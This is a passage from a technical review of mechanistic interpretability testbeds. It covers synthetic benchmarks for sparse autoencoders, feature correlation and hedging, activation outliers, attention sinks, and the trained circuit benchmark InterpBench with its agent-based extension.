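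A curve through activations may also show structure that the model doesn't use. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved Llama 3.1 8B's representation of the weekday around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step in another direction, derived from phrases about early and late times, changed it by one to two hours. They concluded that the representation behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous ring, but noted that weekdays are discrete anyway and that colours might behave differently.

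Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that the same model arranges months in a circle but doesn't add them by moving around the circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds six and eight in base 10, then converts 14 into February.

These results affect what should replace the linear generator, but they don't justify keeping it. Seven separate states for the days of the week would be seven mutually exclusive features, which SynthSAEBench can already produce. It doesn't reproduce their arrangement, because it draws directions at random instead of placing Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday.

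*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the vision model DINO, proposes a different departure from single directions, the Minkowski representation hypothesis. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that are positive and add up to 1, and the network then adds the outputs of several heads. An activation would therefore be a sum of averages:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_{ij}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

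The set $S$ contains the few groups active on that input, and the vectors $v_{ij}$ are called archetypes. Giving one archetype more weight takes weight from the others in its group, whereas a feature in the linear generator can become stronger without affecting the rest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add this structure and manifolds to their benchmark, though they expect scoring SAEs on manifolds to be difficult.

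### Bending the planted directions

One way to check for a shared assumption is to test the method on data from a second generator that violates the assumption by a known amount. *AdjointFlow* (2026) does this for a method of reconstructing objects from scattered waves. The training data came from a numerical solver of 8th-order accuracy, and the test data from 6th-order and 4th-order solvers. Performance hardly changed, except on one of the three datasets when the 4th-order solver was used. All the solvers approximate the same physics, so this shows that the method tolerates numerical differences, but not that it would tolerate wrong equations.

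For SAEs, one could let each planted direction swing. The generator would replace the fixed direction $d_i$ with

$$\cos\theta\; d_i + \sin\theta\; e_i$$

where $e_i$ is perpendicular to $d_i$, and $\theta$ is drawn afresh for each input between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 0$ this is the ordinary linear generator, and at 180 degrees each feature is a full circle. The formula for tiling also gives the share of a feature's squared length that a single latent along $d_i$ would miss.

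| Largest swing $\kappa$ | 0° | 10° | 22.5° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share missed by one latent | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Researchers would increase $\kappa$, retrain the SAE each time, and see when recovery starts to fall. The answer key would have to be the plane containing $d_i$ and $e_i$ instead of the direction $d_i$. Otherwise, an SAE that represented the plane well could get a lower score for not matching a single line. Nobody knows how far a language model's features bend, so the result would be a tolerance, such as "reliable up to 20 degrees", which researchers could compare with the curves they measure in real models.

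## What changes when features are correlated and unequally frequent?

The builder of a generator also has to decide which features occur together and how often each occurs. The simplest choice is to make features independent and equally frequent, as in the basic toy superposition model.

Elhage and colleagues also trained toy models on correlated features. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, the network placed the members of each pair side by side and sometimes merged them. With two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, it kept the features within each set nearly perpendicular. Most of the overlap was therefore between the sets, where it adds little to the loss because those features seldom occur together.

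Real concepts are related in more complicated ways. "Christmas" tends to appear near "December", but also near many other words. Every golden retriever is a dog, and every dog is an animal. Frequencies are also very uneven, with a few words making up much of any text and most words being rare.

### When overlap helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced the random inputs of the toy model with real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words like "the", and recorded which of them occurred in each passage. They trained the toy model to compress these records. Each feature is the presence of one word, so the features are known, but their correlations come from real writing.

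Written out for a single feature $i$, the toy model's output is

$$x'_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i^\top W_j)\, x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The sum is the interference from other features. If features are independent, this interference is noise, and the network does best by keeping it small or letting the ReLU cut it off. If two words always occur together, the network can store both in one dimension by giving each a direction of length 0.71. Each output is then $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, which is exactly right because $x_1 = x_2$. Half of each output comes from interference. The squared weights add up to 1, compared with 2 for two separate directions of length 1, so weight decay (a common training penalty on large weights) favours the shared dimension.

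The trained networks used this kind of constructive interference when they had few dimensions relative to the number of words. With 200 dimensions for the 10,000 words, the directions formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a ring, with "Christmas" pointing in the same direction as "December". Language models show similar clusters and rings, which toy models with independent features don't explain.

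Correlations also make the arrangement of features less arbitrary. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the cosines between class directions in networks trained from ten random starting points. For uncorrelated inputs, the cosines in two networks had a correlation of about 0.17. When all the inputs were correlated with each other, the correlation between networks rose to between 0.80 and 0.92. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) argues that some features share a subspace because their relationships matter, and that treating them as independent directions loses information about those relationships.

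In a trained network, features that fire together may also have related directions. A generator that makes features fire together but draws their directions at random misses this relationship. SynthSAEBench omits it, and so does the next experiment, which has no correlations at all.

### Losing the rare features

Korznikov and colleagues used synthetic activations to test the effect of unequal feature frequency before they turned to language models. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as features. Each activation was the sum of the active features, each scaled by a strength that varied moderately around 1. On average, 20 features were active at a time. In one version, every feature was equally likely to fire. In the other, the probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common feature fired about 20,000 times as often as the rarest.

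They trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, both matching the generator. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch, so the number can vary between inputs. The table shows how many planted features the SAEs recovered. For BatchTopK with equal frequencies, a feature counts as recovered if some latent matched it with a cosine above 0.8.

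| | Equal frequencies | Long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a feature fires | 0.6% | 0.0003% to 6.3% |
| Recovered by TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| Recovered by BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| Recovered by JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Explained variance | About 0.67 (all but TopK) | 0.71 |

An earlier version of the paper gave a single headline figure of 9%, which the current version replaces with the range for three of the four types.

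When feature frequencies were long-tailed, the SAEs recovered almost only the most common features. This helps explain how they could reach an explained variance of 0.71 while missing more than 90% of the features. The most common 7% to 9% of features account for 50% to 59% of all firings and, because the features have similar strengths, roughly the same share of the variance. An SAE that recovered only these features could therefore achieve most of the 0.71.

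That explanation doesn't work for equal frequencies, where three types of SAE explained two thirds of the variance and recovered almost nothing. Crowding is a more likely reason, because with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, many combinations of 20 latents come close to any given activation. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeded because its strict limit on every input leaves fewer alternatives, but they did not test this. Starting a BatchTopK SAE at the planted directions would show whether its training fails to find them.

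The crowding also makes it harder to apply the result to language models. Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension because SAEs on language models often have about 32 latents per dimension. But overlap depends mainly on the number of dimensions. With 20 features active in only 100 dimensions, each one picks up noise from the other 19 of about 0.44 times a typical feature's strength, roughly twice as much as in SynthSAEBench. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their features are independent and argue that a more realistic setting would only be harder. Correlations would make it harder, but it could well have less overlap, which would make it easier.

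TopK's advantage on the simplified data doesn't depend on independent features. In the paper's test of the same four types on SynthSAEBench, which has correlations and a hierarchy, TopK again recovered the features best. With 20 active latents, its mean max cosine similarity was 0.64, against 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. The paper calls TopK's success an artefact of the simplified data because frozen versions did nearly as well as trained ones on Gemma, but those scores don't measure recovery. The advantage may still depend on something else that the two generators have in common.

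### Feature hedging

Correlation causes a different problem when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied the smallest case, which has two perpendicular features $d_1$ and $d_2$, each of strength 1, and an SAE with one latent.

Suppose the latent fires exactly when $d_1$ is present. To minimise squared error, the SAE should output the average of all inputs without $d_1$ when the latent is silent, and the average of all inputs with $d_1$ when it fires. The constant offset supplies the first average, and the latent has to supply the difference:

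$$w = d_1 + \big[P(d_2 \mid d_1) - P(d_2 \mid \text{not } d_1)\big]\, d_2$$

The latent detects $d_1$ perfectly, but its direction includes some of $d_2$ whenever the two features are correlated. The table applies the formula to the four cases that Chanin and colleagues tested. In all four, $d_1$ fires on 25% of inputs.

| Relationship | $P(d_2 \mid d_1)$ | $P(d_2 \mid \text{not } d_1)$ | Amount of $d_2$ in the latent |
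|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| $d_2$ is a child of $d_1$ | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

In the parent-and-child case, mixing lowers the mean squared error from 0.0475 to 0.0400, so an SAE that kept $d_1$ pure would have a higher loss.

The trained SAEs followed this pattern. With independent features, the latent matched $d_1$, and the offset contained $d_2$ at a strength of 0.2, as the calculation predicts. In the parent-and-child case, the child's component was about a quarter as large as the parent's, slightly more than the formula gives. A strong L1 penalty removed the mixing for positively correlated features, because responding to $d_2$ made the latent fire more often. The penalty didn't remove it in the parent-and-child case or with negative correlation, where mixing doesn't make the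 latent fire more.

With a second latent, the SAE learned the merely correlated features correctly, but for the parent and child features, adding one leads to feature absorption. Unlike absorption, hedging comes from the reconstruction error and is worse in smaller SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, because their first groups of latents have to work as very small SAEs.

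Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding latents to trained SAEs. If an old latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, it should lose that part once the feature gets one. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, then continued training two versions of each, one with 64 added latents and one without. They measured how far the old latents in the two versions differed along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the figure for 64 random directions. The result was above zero for every SAE from 128 to 65,536 latents and was much higher for small ones.

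In one case, a single latent was added to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and it came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute used mainly in such links. Hedging is expected in this kind of parent-and-child relationship.

The figures across sizes are less convincing than this example. Evenly drawn random directions are too easy a baseline, as they are for agreement between SAE runs. The average shift should also fall with SAE size even if hedging were equally common at every size, because adding 64 latents to 128 is a large change, while adding them to 65,536 leaves most latents with no new neighbour. The comparison would be fairer if latents were added in proportion to the SAE's size and the random directions were drawn with the covariance of real activations.

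### Too few active latents

An SAE can have enough latents and still make a similar mistake if too few can fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested this with five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. The fifth was correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another SAE, started at the planted directions but trained with an L0 of 1.8, moved away from them, and the latents for the first four features each took on part of the fifth feature's direction.

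This happens because the SAE now has to leave out a latent on some inputs. If two features tend to occur together, a latent for one can partly make up for the omission by including a little of the other. When the correlation was negative, the latents took on a negative amount of the fifth feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find this especially worrying for language, where most pairs of topics rarely occur together, so a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of Harry Potter.

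They compared a trained SAE with one built from the planted directions, using 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73 and the planted one 4.88. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the planted dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error, so training won't settle on it from any starting point. SAEs are usually compared by plotting reconstruction against sparsity, but at a low L0 this plot would rank the correct dictionary below a wrong one.

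Setting L0 too high also produced mixed latents, but many others stayed correct, and the error was easier to fix than setting L0 too low. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 never fully recovered.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose finding the right L0 for a language model by measuring the average absolute cosine between pairs of latents, which should be higher when latents contain parts of the same features. In the synthetic data, this average was lowest at the true L0. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing scores peaked near that L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most public SAEs are too sparse, since many have an L0 below 100.

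The agreement with probing is useful evidence, because probing doesn't depend on the overlap between latents. But the lowest point of the Gemma curve lies somewhere in a long flat stretch, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. The main synthetic experiments also used perpendicular features, for which the least overlap is obviously right, so they don't show whether the measure works when features overlap. In the word model of Prieto and colleagues, related words have overlapping directions, so a correct dictionary would overlap too, and an SAE with less overlap might be less accurate. Training SAEs on that model's activations would test the measure under real correlations while the correct answer is still known.

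### Adding the missing statistics

SynthSAEBench includes correlation, hierarchy and unequal frequency together. To make features fire together, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give each one a hidden random number on every input and let the feature fire if its number is high enough:

$$g_i = \sum_{k=1}^{25} F_{ik}\,\epsilon_k + \sqrt{\delta_i}\,\eta_i, \qquad z_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ g_i > \tau_i$$

All features share the 25 random numbers $\epsilon_k$, and each feature $i$ also has its own random number $\eta_i$. All of these numbers are standard normal. The weights $F_{ik}$ are random, with a typical size of 0.1, and $\delta_i$ is set so that $g_i$ has variance 1. The threshold $\tau_i$ then determines how often the feature fires, and a threshold of 1.64 makes it fire on 5% of inputs. Two features that depend on the shared numbers in similar ways tend to cross their thresholds on the same inputs.

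These settings make the correlations very weak. The correlation between two hidden numbers is a sum of 25 products, each about 0.01 in size with a random sign, so it is typically about 0.05 in size. If two features each fire on 5% of inputs, a correlation of 0.05 means one fires on about 6% of the inputs where the other does. By the hedging formula, this would mix in only about 1% of the other feature.

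The hierarchy creates much stronger dependence. It consists of 128 trees that extend three levels below the root, with four children per parent. After randomly drawing which features fire, the program switches off every child whose parent is inactive. If several children of one parent would fire, it keeps one at random, since siblings are meant to be mutually exclusive, like "dog" and "bird". Both rules make children fire less often, so the program raises their initial firing probabilities to compensate. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's.

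The probability of the $i$-th feature follows a power law, proportional to $i^{-0.5}$ and rescaled to run from 0.4 down to 0.0005. The most common feature therefore fires 800 times as often as the rarest, a much smaller ratio than the 20,000 in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment.

Few of these settings come from measurements of a real model:

| Setting | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of activations | Mean 28, standard deviation 5 | Measured in one layer of Pythia-160m |
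| Shape of the frequency distribution | Power law | General finding about concepts in natural data |
| Exponent and range of frequencies | 0.5; from 0.0005 to 0.4 | Chosen |
| Number of features | 16,384 | Compromise with computing speed |
| Strength of correlations | 25 shared numbers, weights about 0.1 | Guessed |
| Depth and size of the hierarchy | 128 trees, three levels below the root | Guessed |

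The guessed values are hard to measure. Researchers could count how often SAE latents fire together, but hedging and absorption both change when latents fire, so the SAE's mistakes would distort the estimates. Word counts like those of Prieto and colleagues avoid this problem and could at least replace the random correlations with real ones, although words are only a rough substitute for a model's features.

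### Changing one statistic at a time

When nobody knows the right value of a setting, a benchmark's builder can vary it and report how the scores change. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this for several settings of SynthSAEBench. As they strengthened the correlations, explained variance rose for every type of SAE except Matryoshka, while F1 fell slightly and MCC showed no clear trend. Reconstruction improved while the latents became slightly worse detectors, as one would expect from hedging. When they made each feature's strength more variable, MCC rose and F1 fell, so reporting only one of these scores would have hidden the change in the other.

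Correlation could still be harmful despite its small measured effect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that overlap and hierarchy hide its effect, but they also tested a narrow range of correlations. They raised the typical weight from 0 to 0.25, but the program shrinks all the weights if the shared numbers would account for more than 99% of any feature's variance. With 16,384 features, this should start at a weight of about 0.125, where the typical correlation is still only 0.08, so the second half of the range adds almost no correlation. It would be better to plot the scores against the actual correlations in the data.

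Spreading the probabilities also makes most features rarer, so frequency needs similar care. In Korznikov and colleagues' long-tailed data, the median feature fires about once in 2,200 inputs, compared with once in 160 when all frequencies are equal. The rarest fires about once in 316,000. TopK's fall from 99.9% to 43% could therefore mean that SAEs learn common features at the expense of rare ones, or that the training data contained too few examples of the rare ones. Widening the range in steps, and training for longer at each step, would help to separate these explanations. If recovery depends only on the number of times a feature occurs in training, more data should fix the problem.

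Some effects appear only when two settings change together. In the two-feature experiments, correlation did not harm an SAE with enough latents unless one feature was the other's child. If researchers vary correlation only on large SAEs with the right L0, the resulting curve could be almost flat, and it would not show the mixing that starts when the SAE is too small or its L0 is too low. Researchers should therefore repeat the measurements with fewer latents and with a lower L0, since SAEs on language models probably have too few latents and often too low an L0.

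## What do trained transformers contain that testbeds lack?

A builder can add correlation and unequal frequency to a testbed by changing how its features fire. Trained transformers also contain nuisance structure, which is structure outside the features or circuits a researcher is looking for that can still change what a method finds.

### Outliers, sinks and backups

In many transformers, a few coordinates of the activation vector take enormous values. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes these massive activations as nearly constant values that occur in fixed coordinates, mainly on the first token of a text or on delimiters. They can distort any score based on squared error. Suppose 768 coordinates each have a variance of 1, but on one token in 1,000 a single coordinate jumps to 1,000. An SAE that reconstructed only that jump would explain 57% of the total variance.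 *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations emerge abruptly within a single layer, so a testbed builder who copies the statistics of one layer may miss them.

Trained transformers also contain tokens that absorb attention, called attention sinks. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is useful, and this is often the first token. Someone who reads attention weights as a measure of importance would conclude that the first token matters a great deal, even if the head copies almost nothing from it. Sinks and massive activations often occur together, but they are separable. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that changing the normalisation can suppress massive activations and leave the sinks in place, and *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) reports the same result from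 weakening certain gradients during training. A builder could therefore add either one to a testbed without the other.

Normalisation layers rescale the activations at each position before the next component uses them, so each component's influence depends on all the others. If two components write perpendicular vectors of lengths 3 and 4, their sum has length 5. A layer that rescales the sum to length 1 leaves contributions of 0.6 and 0.8. Removing the first component raises the second contribution to 1, although the second component hasn't changed. In a patching experiment, the second component would seem to have compensated for the loss of the first.

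Other components may really compensate. Much of the evidence comes from a circuit in GPT-2 Small for indirect object identification (IOI), which is the task in the earlier example about Anna, Tom and the book. Some heads in this circuit seem to be backups that take over when a researcher removes the main ones. A dormant backup looks irrelevant in the intact model, so a method that removes one component at a time will miss it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the main components first and then measures which others have become more important. It scored an AUC of 0.941 at finding the known backup heads, against 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true component ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.)

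*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some heads that look like backups are counterweights, which constantly push against the main heads' output and push less when the main heads are removed. All seven IOI heads that followed the paper's predicted pattern were counterweights. A testbed builder would have to plant the two kinds differently because counterweights, unlike backups, are active in the intact model.

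SAEs trained on language models also have dense latents, which fire on a large share of inputs. Each one uses up much of the sparsity budget, since a latent that fires on half of all inputs adds 0.5 to L0. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that these latents carry real information and are not just training failures. In a model's final layer, it found 21 dense latents that raise or lower the probability of many next tokens with the same first letter. These were 20% of the layer's dense latents, so about 105 latents there fired on more than 10% of inputs. SynthSAEBench's frequency settings imply that only about 15 of its 16,384 planted features fire that often.

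In a real circuit, each component may contribute only a little. Gupta and colleagues replaced the activation of one GPT-2 component at a time with its value on another sentence, and counted how often the model's answer was wrong. The median error rate was 1.4% for components in the published IOI circuit and 0.8% for those outside it. The 0.8% is probably not an effect at all, because the count includes sentences that GPT-2 would have got wrong anyway, and half of the outside components scored between 0.7% and 0.8%. A method that kept only components with a large individual effect would miss most of the published circuit. It would also select the first MLP. Replacing that component's activation changed almost every answer, but the researchers who found the circuit had not studied it.

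### Adding an outlier to clean data

In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Simon, Adams and Zou added a single complication to clean synthetic data in controlled amounts. They wanted to explain why the same SAE settings left almost no dead latents (latents that never fire on any input) on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. They suspected the cause was coordinates with a large, nearly constant value on every input. These differ from massive activations, which appear on particular tokens.

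Their clean data are the sparse sums mentioned earlier, with five of 100 features active at a time, in 50 dimensions. They then added the same vector to every activation, with one non-zero coordinate. They measured the size of the outlier by

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation and $\sigma$ lists the standard deviations of the coordinates. From their settings, $\|\sigma\|$ works out at about 3.1. A $\gamma$ of 20 therefore requires a constant of about 63 in one coordinate, while a typical coordinate varies with a standard deviation of only 0.44.

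The damage occurs before training starts. Each latent begins with a random encoder direction $w$ of length 1 and no bias, so its input is

$$w^\top x = w^\top \mu + w^\top (x - \mu)$$

The first term is the same for every input. At $\gamma = 20$ its magnitude is typically about 9, and it is equally likely to be positive or negative. The second term depends on the input, but it exceeds 1.9 only about once in 100,000 inputs. A latent whose first term is below −1.9 will therefore almost certainly never fire. TopK makes this worse because it selects the few latents with the largest first terms on nearly every input.

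Simon and colleagues derived the share of latents that are dead at the start. For 100,000 test inputs, it is roughly

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right) \ \text{(never above zero)}, \qquad \Phi\left(t - \frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right) \ \text{(never selected by TopK)}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $t$ depends on how many latents TopK keeps. For five out of 100, $t$ is 1.64. The table applies the formulas to this case, and the last column includes the latents in the column before it.

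| $\gamma$ | Constant added | Never above zero | Never selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 20% | 79% |
| 10 | 31 | 34% | 89% |
| 20 | 63 | 42% | 92% |
| 50 | 157 | 47% | 94% |

In the experiments, the number of dead latents rose steadily with $\gamma$ and closely matched the formulas, although the TopK formula is accurate only when $\gamma$ is above about 3.

Training revives some dead latents, but slowly. At a $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% were still dead after two million steps. An SAE can cancel the constant by learning it as a bias, but at these values of $\gamma$ the bias had reached only 50% to 70% of the right value. With the bias frozen, latents stuck below zero never revived, while those that were dead only because other latents outranked them in TopK did.

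Setting the bias to the average activation before training fixes this. At $\gamma = 40$, it raised the mean max cosine similarity with the planted features from 0.38 to 0.97. Since 100 random directions in 50 dimensions would score about 0.35, the SAE without this fix had recovered almost none of the planted features, even though the data suited it perfectly in every other way.

Real activations followed the same pattern. Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents that never rose above zero, and 0.89 with the share that TopK never selected. The problem is mild in language models, and the researchers could train SAEs without dead latents on every one they tried. On ESM3, a protein model, setting the bias first raised the number of known biological concepts that an SAE captured from 73 to 127.

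Evo1, a genomic model, was an exception. After the same correction, 73% of its latents were still dead at the start, because four of its 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. The synthetic data had no such imbalance, so a researcher who used only that data would have expected the correction to work on Evo1 too.

### What Tracr leaves out

Tracr's compiled transformers lack most of these complications, and their variables line up with the axes. They have no normalisation layers. The compiler turns each operation into a single block, so no component has a backup. Some layers leave the residual stream unchanged, such as the first and last of the four layers in the model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens.

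Attention in a compiled model is also nearly all or nothing. By default, the compiler multiplies the attention scores by 100, so the selected tokens share the attention equally and the others get almost none. Lindner and colleagues point out that real circuits often make some tokens a little more or less probable, which RASP programs can't express.

Tracr does include a simple form of attention sink. Every input starts with a special token, and a head attends to it when the program selects no other token. Lindner and colleagues added this behavior for practical reasons and note that real models sometimes behave similarly.

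Most weights in a compiled model are zero, so they look very different from learned ones. Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in the compiled fraction model with that of a transformer trained on the same task. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 6.87. The zeros could reveal much of the circuit, because a layer whose weights are all zero can't be part of it. Lindner and colleagues also mention the opposite risk, that a good method might fail on compiled models because it depends on something only real models have.

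### Training a network to follow a known circuit

InterpBench keeps Tracr's circuits but replaces the hand-written weights with trained ones. Gupta and colleagues start with a compiled model and create a new transformer with the same number of layers and up to four attention heads per layer. They assign each head in the compiled model to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one, and each MLP to the MLP in the same layer. The new model's remaining components are outside the circuit.

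They then train the new network with interchange interventions, the kind of swap that Méloux and colleagues used to test algorithms for XOR. Suppose the base input is "x a c x" and the replacement values come from "c x a a". In the fraction program, replacing `is_x` changes its values from 1, 0, 0, 1 to 0, 1, 0, 0. The output changes from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. When the researchers make the corresponding replacement in the new network, its output should change in the same way. The first loss penalises any difference:

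$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \text{Loss}\big(\text{compiled model after the swap},\ \text{new network after the swap}\big)$$

This is interchange intervention training, an earlier method by Geiger and colleagues. It never intervenes on components outside the circuit, so they can still take part in the computation. For example, suppose the program computes $3x + 2$. The assigned component could compute this while one spare component adds $x$ and another subtracts it. The output would be correct, and swapping the assigned component would have the right effect, but swapping either spare component alone would change the answer.

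Strict interchange intervention training adds a second loss to prevent this. It swaps the activation of a component outside the circuit and penalises the network if its output is no longer the correct answer $y$ for the base input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \text{Loss}\big(y,\ \text{new network after swapping an outside component}\big)$$

A third loss rewards correct answers when nobody intervenes. The researchers trained the 16 main models until they passed every check on held-out data. Networks trained without the strictness loss often had outside components with large effects, but those trained with it had almost none.

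Gupta and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that the new networks are more realistic than Tracr's. On the fraction task, the new network's weights had a divergence of 0.16 from those of an ordinarily trained transformer, compared with 6.87 for Tracr's. The researchers also ran ACDC, a circuit-discovery method, on each kind of network and measured accuracy after disabling the parts it rejected at various thresholds. Across five tasks, the new networks' accuracies had an average correlation of 0.80 with those of ordinary transformers, compared with 0.57 for Tracr's. Finally, ACDC generally found circuits less easily in the new networks than in Tracr's.

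The weight comparison is the weakest of the three, because randomly shuffling a network's weights would destroy its circuit without changing their distribution. The strictness loss didn't improve realism on either numerical measure. Without it, the divergence was 0.12 and the correlation 0.86, although Gupta and colleagues consider the differences from training with it too small to support a conclusion. The ordinary transformers were small networks that each learned one simple task, so resembling them doesn't imply resembling a language model.

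### How circuit discovery fared

ACDC works backwards from the output and deletes each connection whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. Gupta and colleagues compared it with four other methods on the 16 main models. Subnetwork probing learns to keep as few components as possible, and a second version does the same for connections. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. EAP with integrated gradients averages several gradients to smooth these estimates.

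Each method's score is its AUC on the circuit's connections. The table shows how often a randomly chosen score for ACDC was higher than a randomly chosen score for the other method.

| Compared with ACDC | ACDC higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing (components) | 74% | 0.0004 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 56% | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing (connections) | 54% | 0.03 |

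ACDC was clearly better than the first two. Gupta and colleagues also count its lead over the connection version of subnetwork probing as significant, but 54% is close to an even split. An earlier comparison, which used mostly circuits researchers had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

The gradients in InterpBench's networks were very small, possibly because the networks were trained to perfect scores. Gupta and colleagues think this may explain why subnetwork probing and plain EAP did worse. If so, the training procedure added a complication that ordinary transformers may not have. They describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, on which failure means that a method won't be reliable on large language models either. But a method that failed because of small gradients might still be reliable on models without them.

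### What remains artificial

Strict training removes some of the structure that makes real circuits hard to find. On 11 of the 16 tasks, swapping any circuit component changed the answer every time. For the IOI circuit in GPT-2, the median rate was 1.4%. On 15 tasks, every component in the circuit had a larger effect than any component outside it. A trivial baseline that swapped each component and ranked them by effect would therefore identify the circuit's components perfectly on those tasks, though not necessarily the connections between them. This is expected, because the training used the same kind of intervention.

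Other interventions on the outside components did change some models' answers. The strictness loss lets an outside component contribute to the output as long as its contribution is constant, and setting the component to zero removes that contribution. In the most extreme model, zeroing a single outside component could change every answer. Gupta and colleagues also replaced all the outside components with their average activations at once. Accuracy on the 14 classification tasks then ranged from 63% to 100%. On the fraction task, none of the answers stayed within 0.05 of the correct value, and 16% were off by more than 0.25.

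Such a drastic intervention may push the activations outside their usual range. Or the outside components may have been backing each other up, since the original strictness loss tested only one at a time. For the 69 models they added later, Gupta and colleagues discouraged this by swapping a random half of the outside components together. That makes the answer key more accurate, but it also trains away the kind of redundancy found in real models.

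*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) turns 84 InterpBench models into a benchmark called AgenticInterpBench. A language-model agent receives a circuit and must run experiments to work out what each component does. The benchmark has 163 components, each with a description and one of five role labels. The most accurate agent at labeling, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the right label for 79% of them, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label. An agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the best descriptions by a small margin and identified the overall task for 83% of the circuits.

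Khan and colleagues then tried three of the agents on a ten-component circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. The components include redundant heads and others that look important from their outputs but have little causal effect. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's, and one of Gemini's. One small circuit can't establish how the agents compare in general, and the researchers had to work out the reference answers for Llama themselves. Gemini often treated a component as a cause merely because its output correlated with the answer. The benchmark gives an agent little opportunity to make this mistake, because it provides only components that belong to the circuit.

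### Measuring the gap and closing it in steps

A builder can look for missing nuisance structure by computing the same statistics on the testbed and the real model, then add what is missing in increasing amounts. The table suggests how to do this for each complication.

| Complication | Statistic to compare | How to increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant outliers | $\gamma$ | Lengthen the constant offset |
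| Massive activations | Largest coordinate relative to a typical one | Raise one coordinate on selected tokens |
| Attention sinks | Share of attention on the first token | Raise that token's attention score |
| Normalisation | Change in other contributions after removing one | Blend normalised and unnormalised activations |
| Backups | Change in other components' effects after removing one | Add a copy that takes over part of the function |
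| Dense features | Share of features that fire on over 10% of inputs | Raise some firing probabilities |
| Weak contributions | Distribution of single-component effects | Split one component's output among several |

The statistics can mislead. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, layers with a higher raw $\gamma$ had fewer dead latents, with a rank correlation of −0.61. Simon and colleagues traced this to activation lengths that vary widely between tokens, which inflates $\sigma$ but doesn't affect which latents TopK selects. They therefore normalise each token before measuring $\gamma$, which increased it in this model by a median factor of 5.3. A builder who matched the raw value would have made the outlier much too small.

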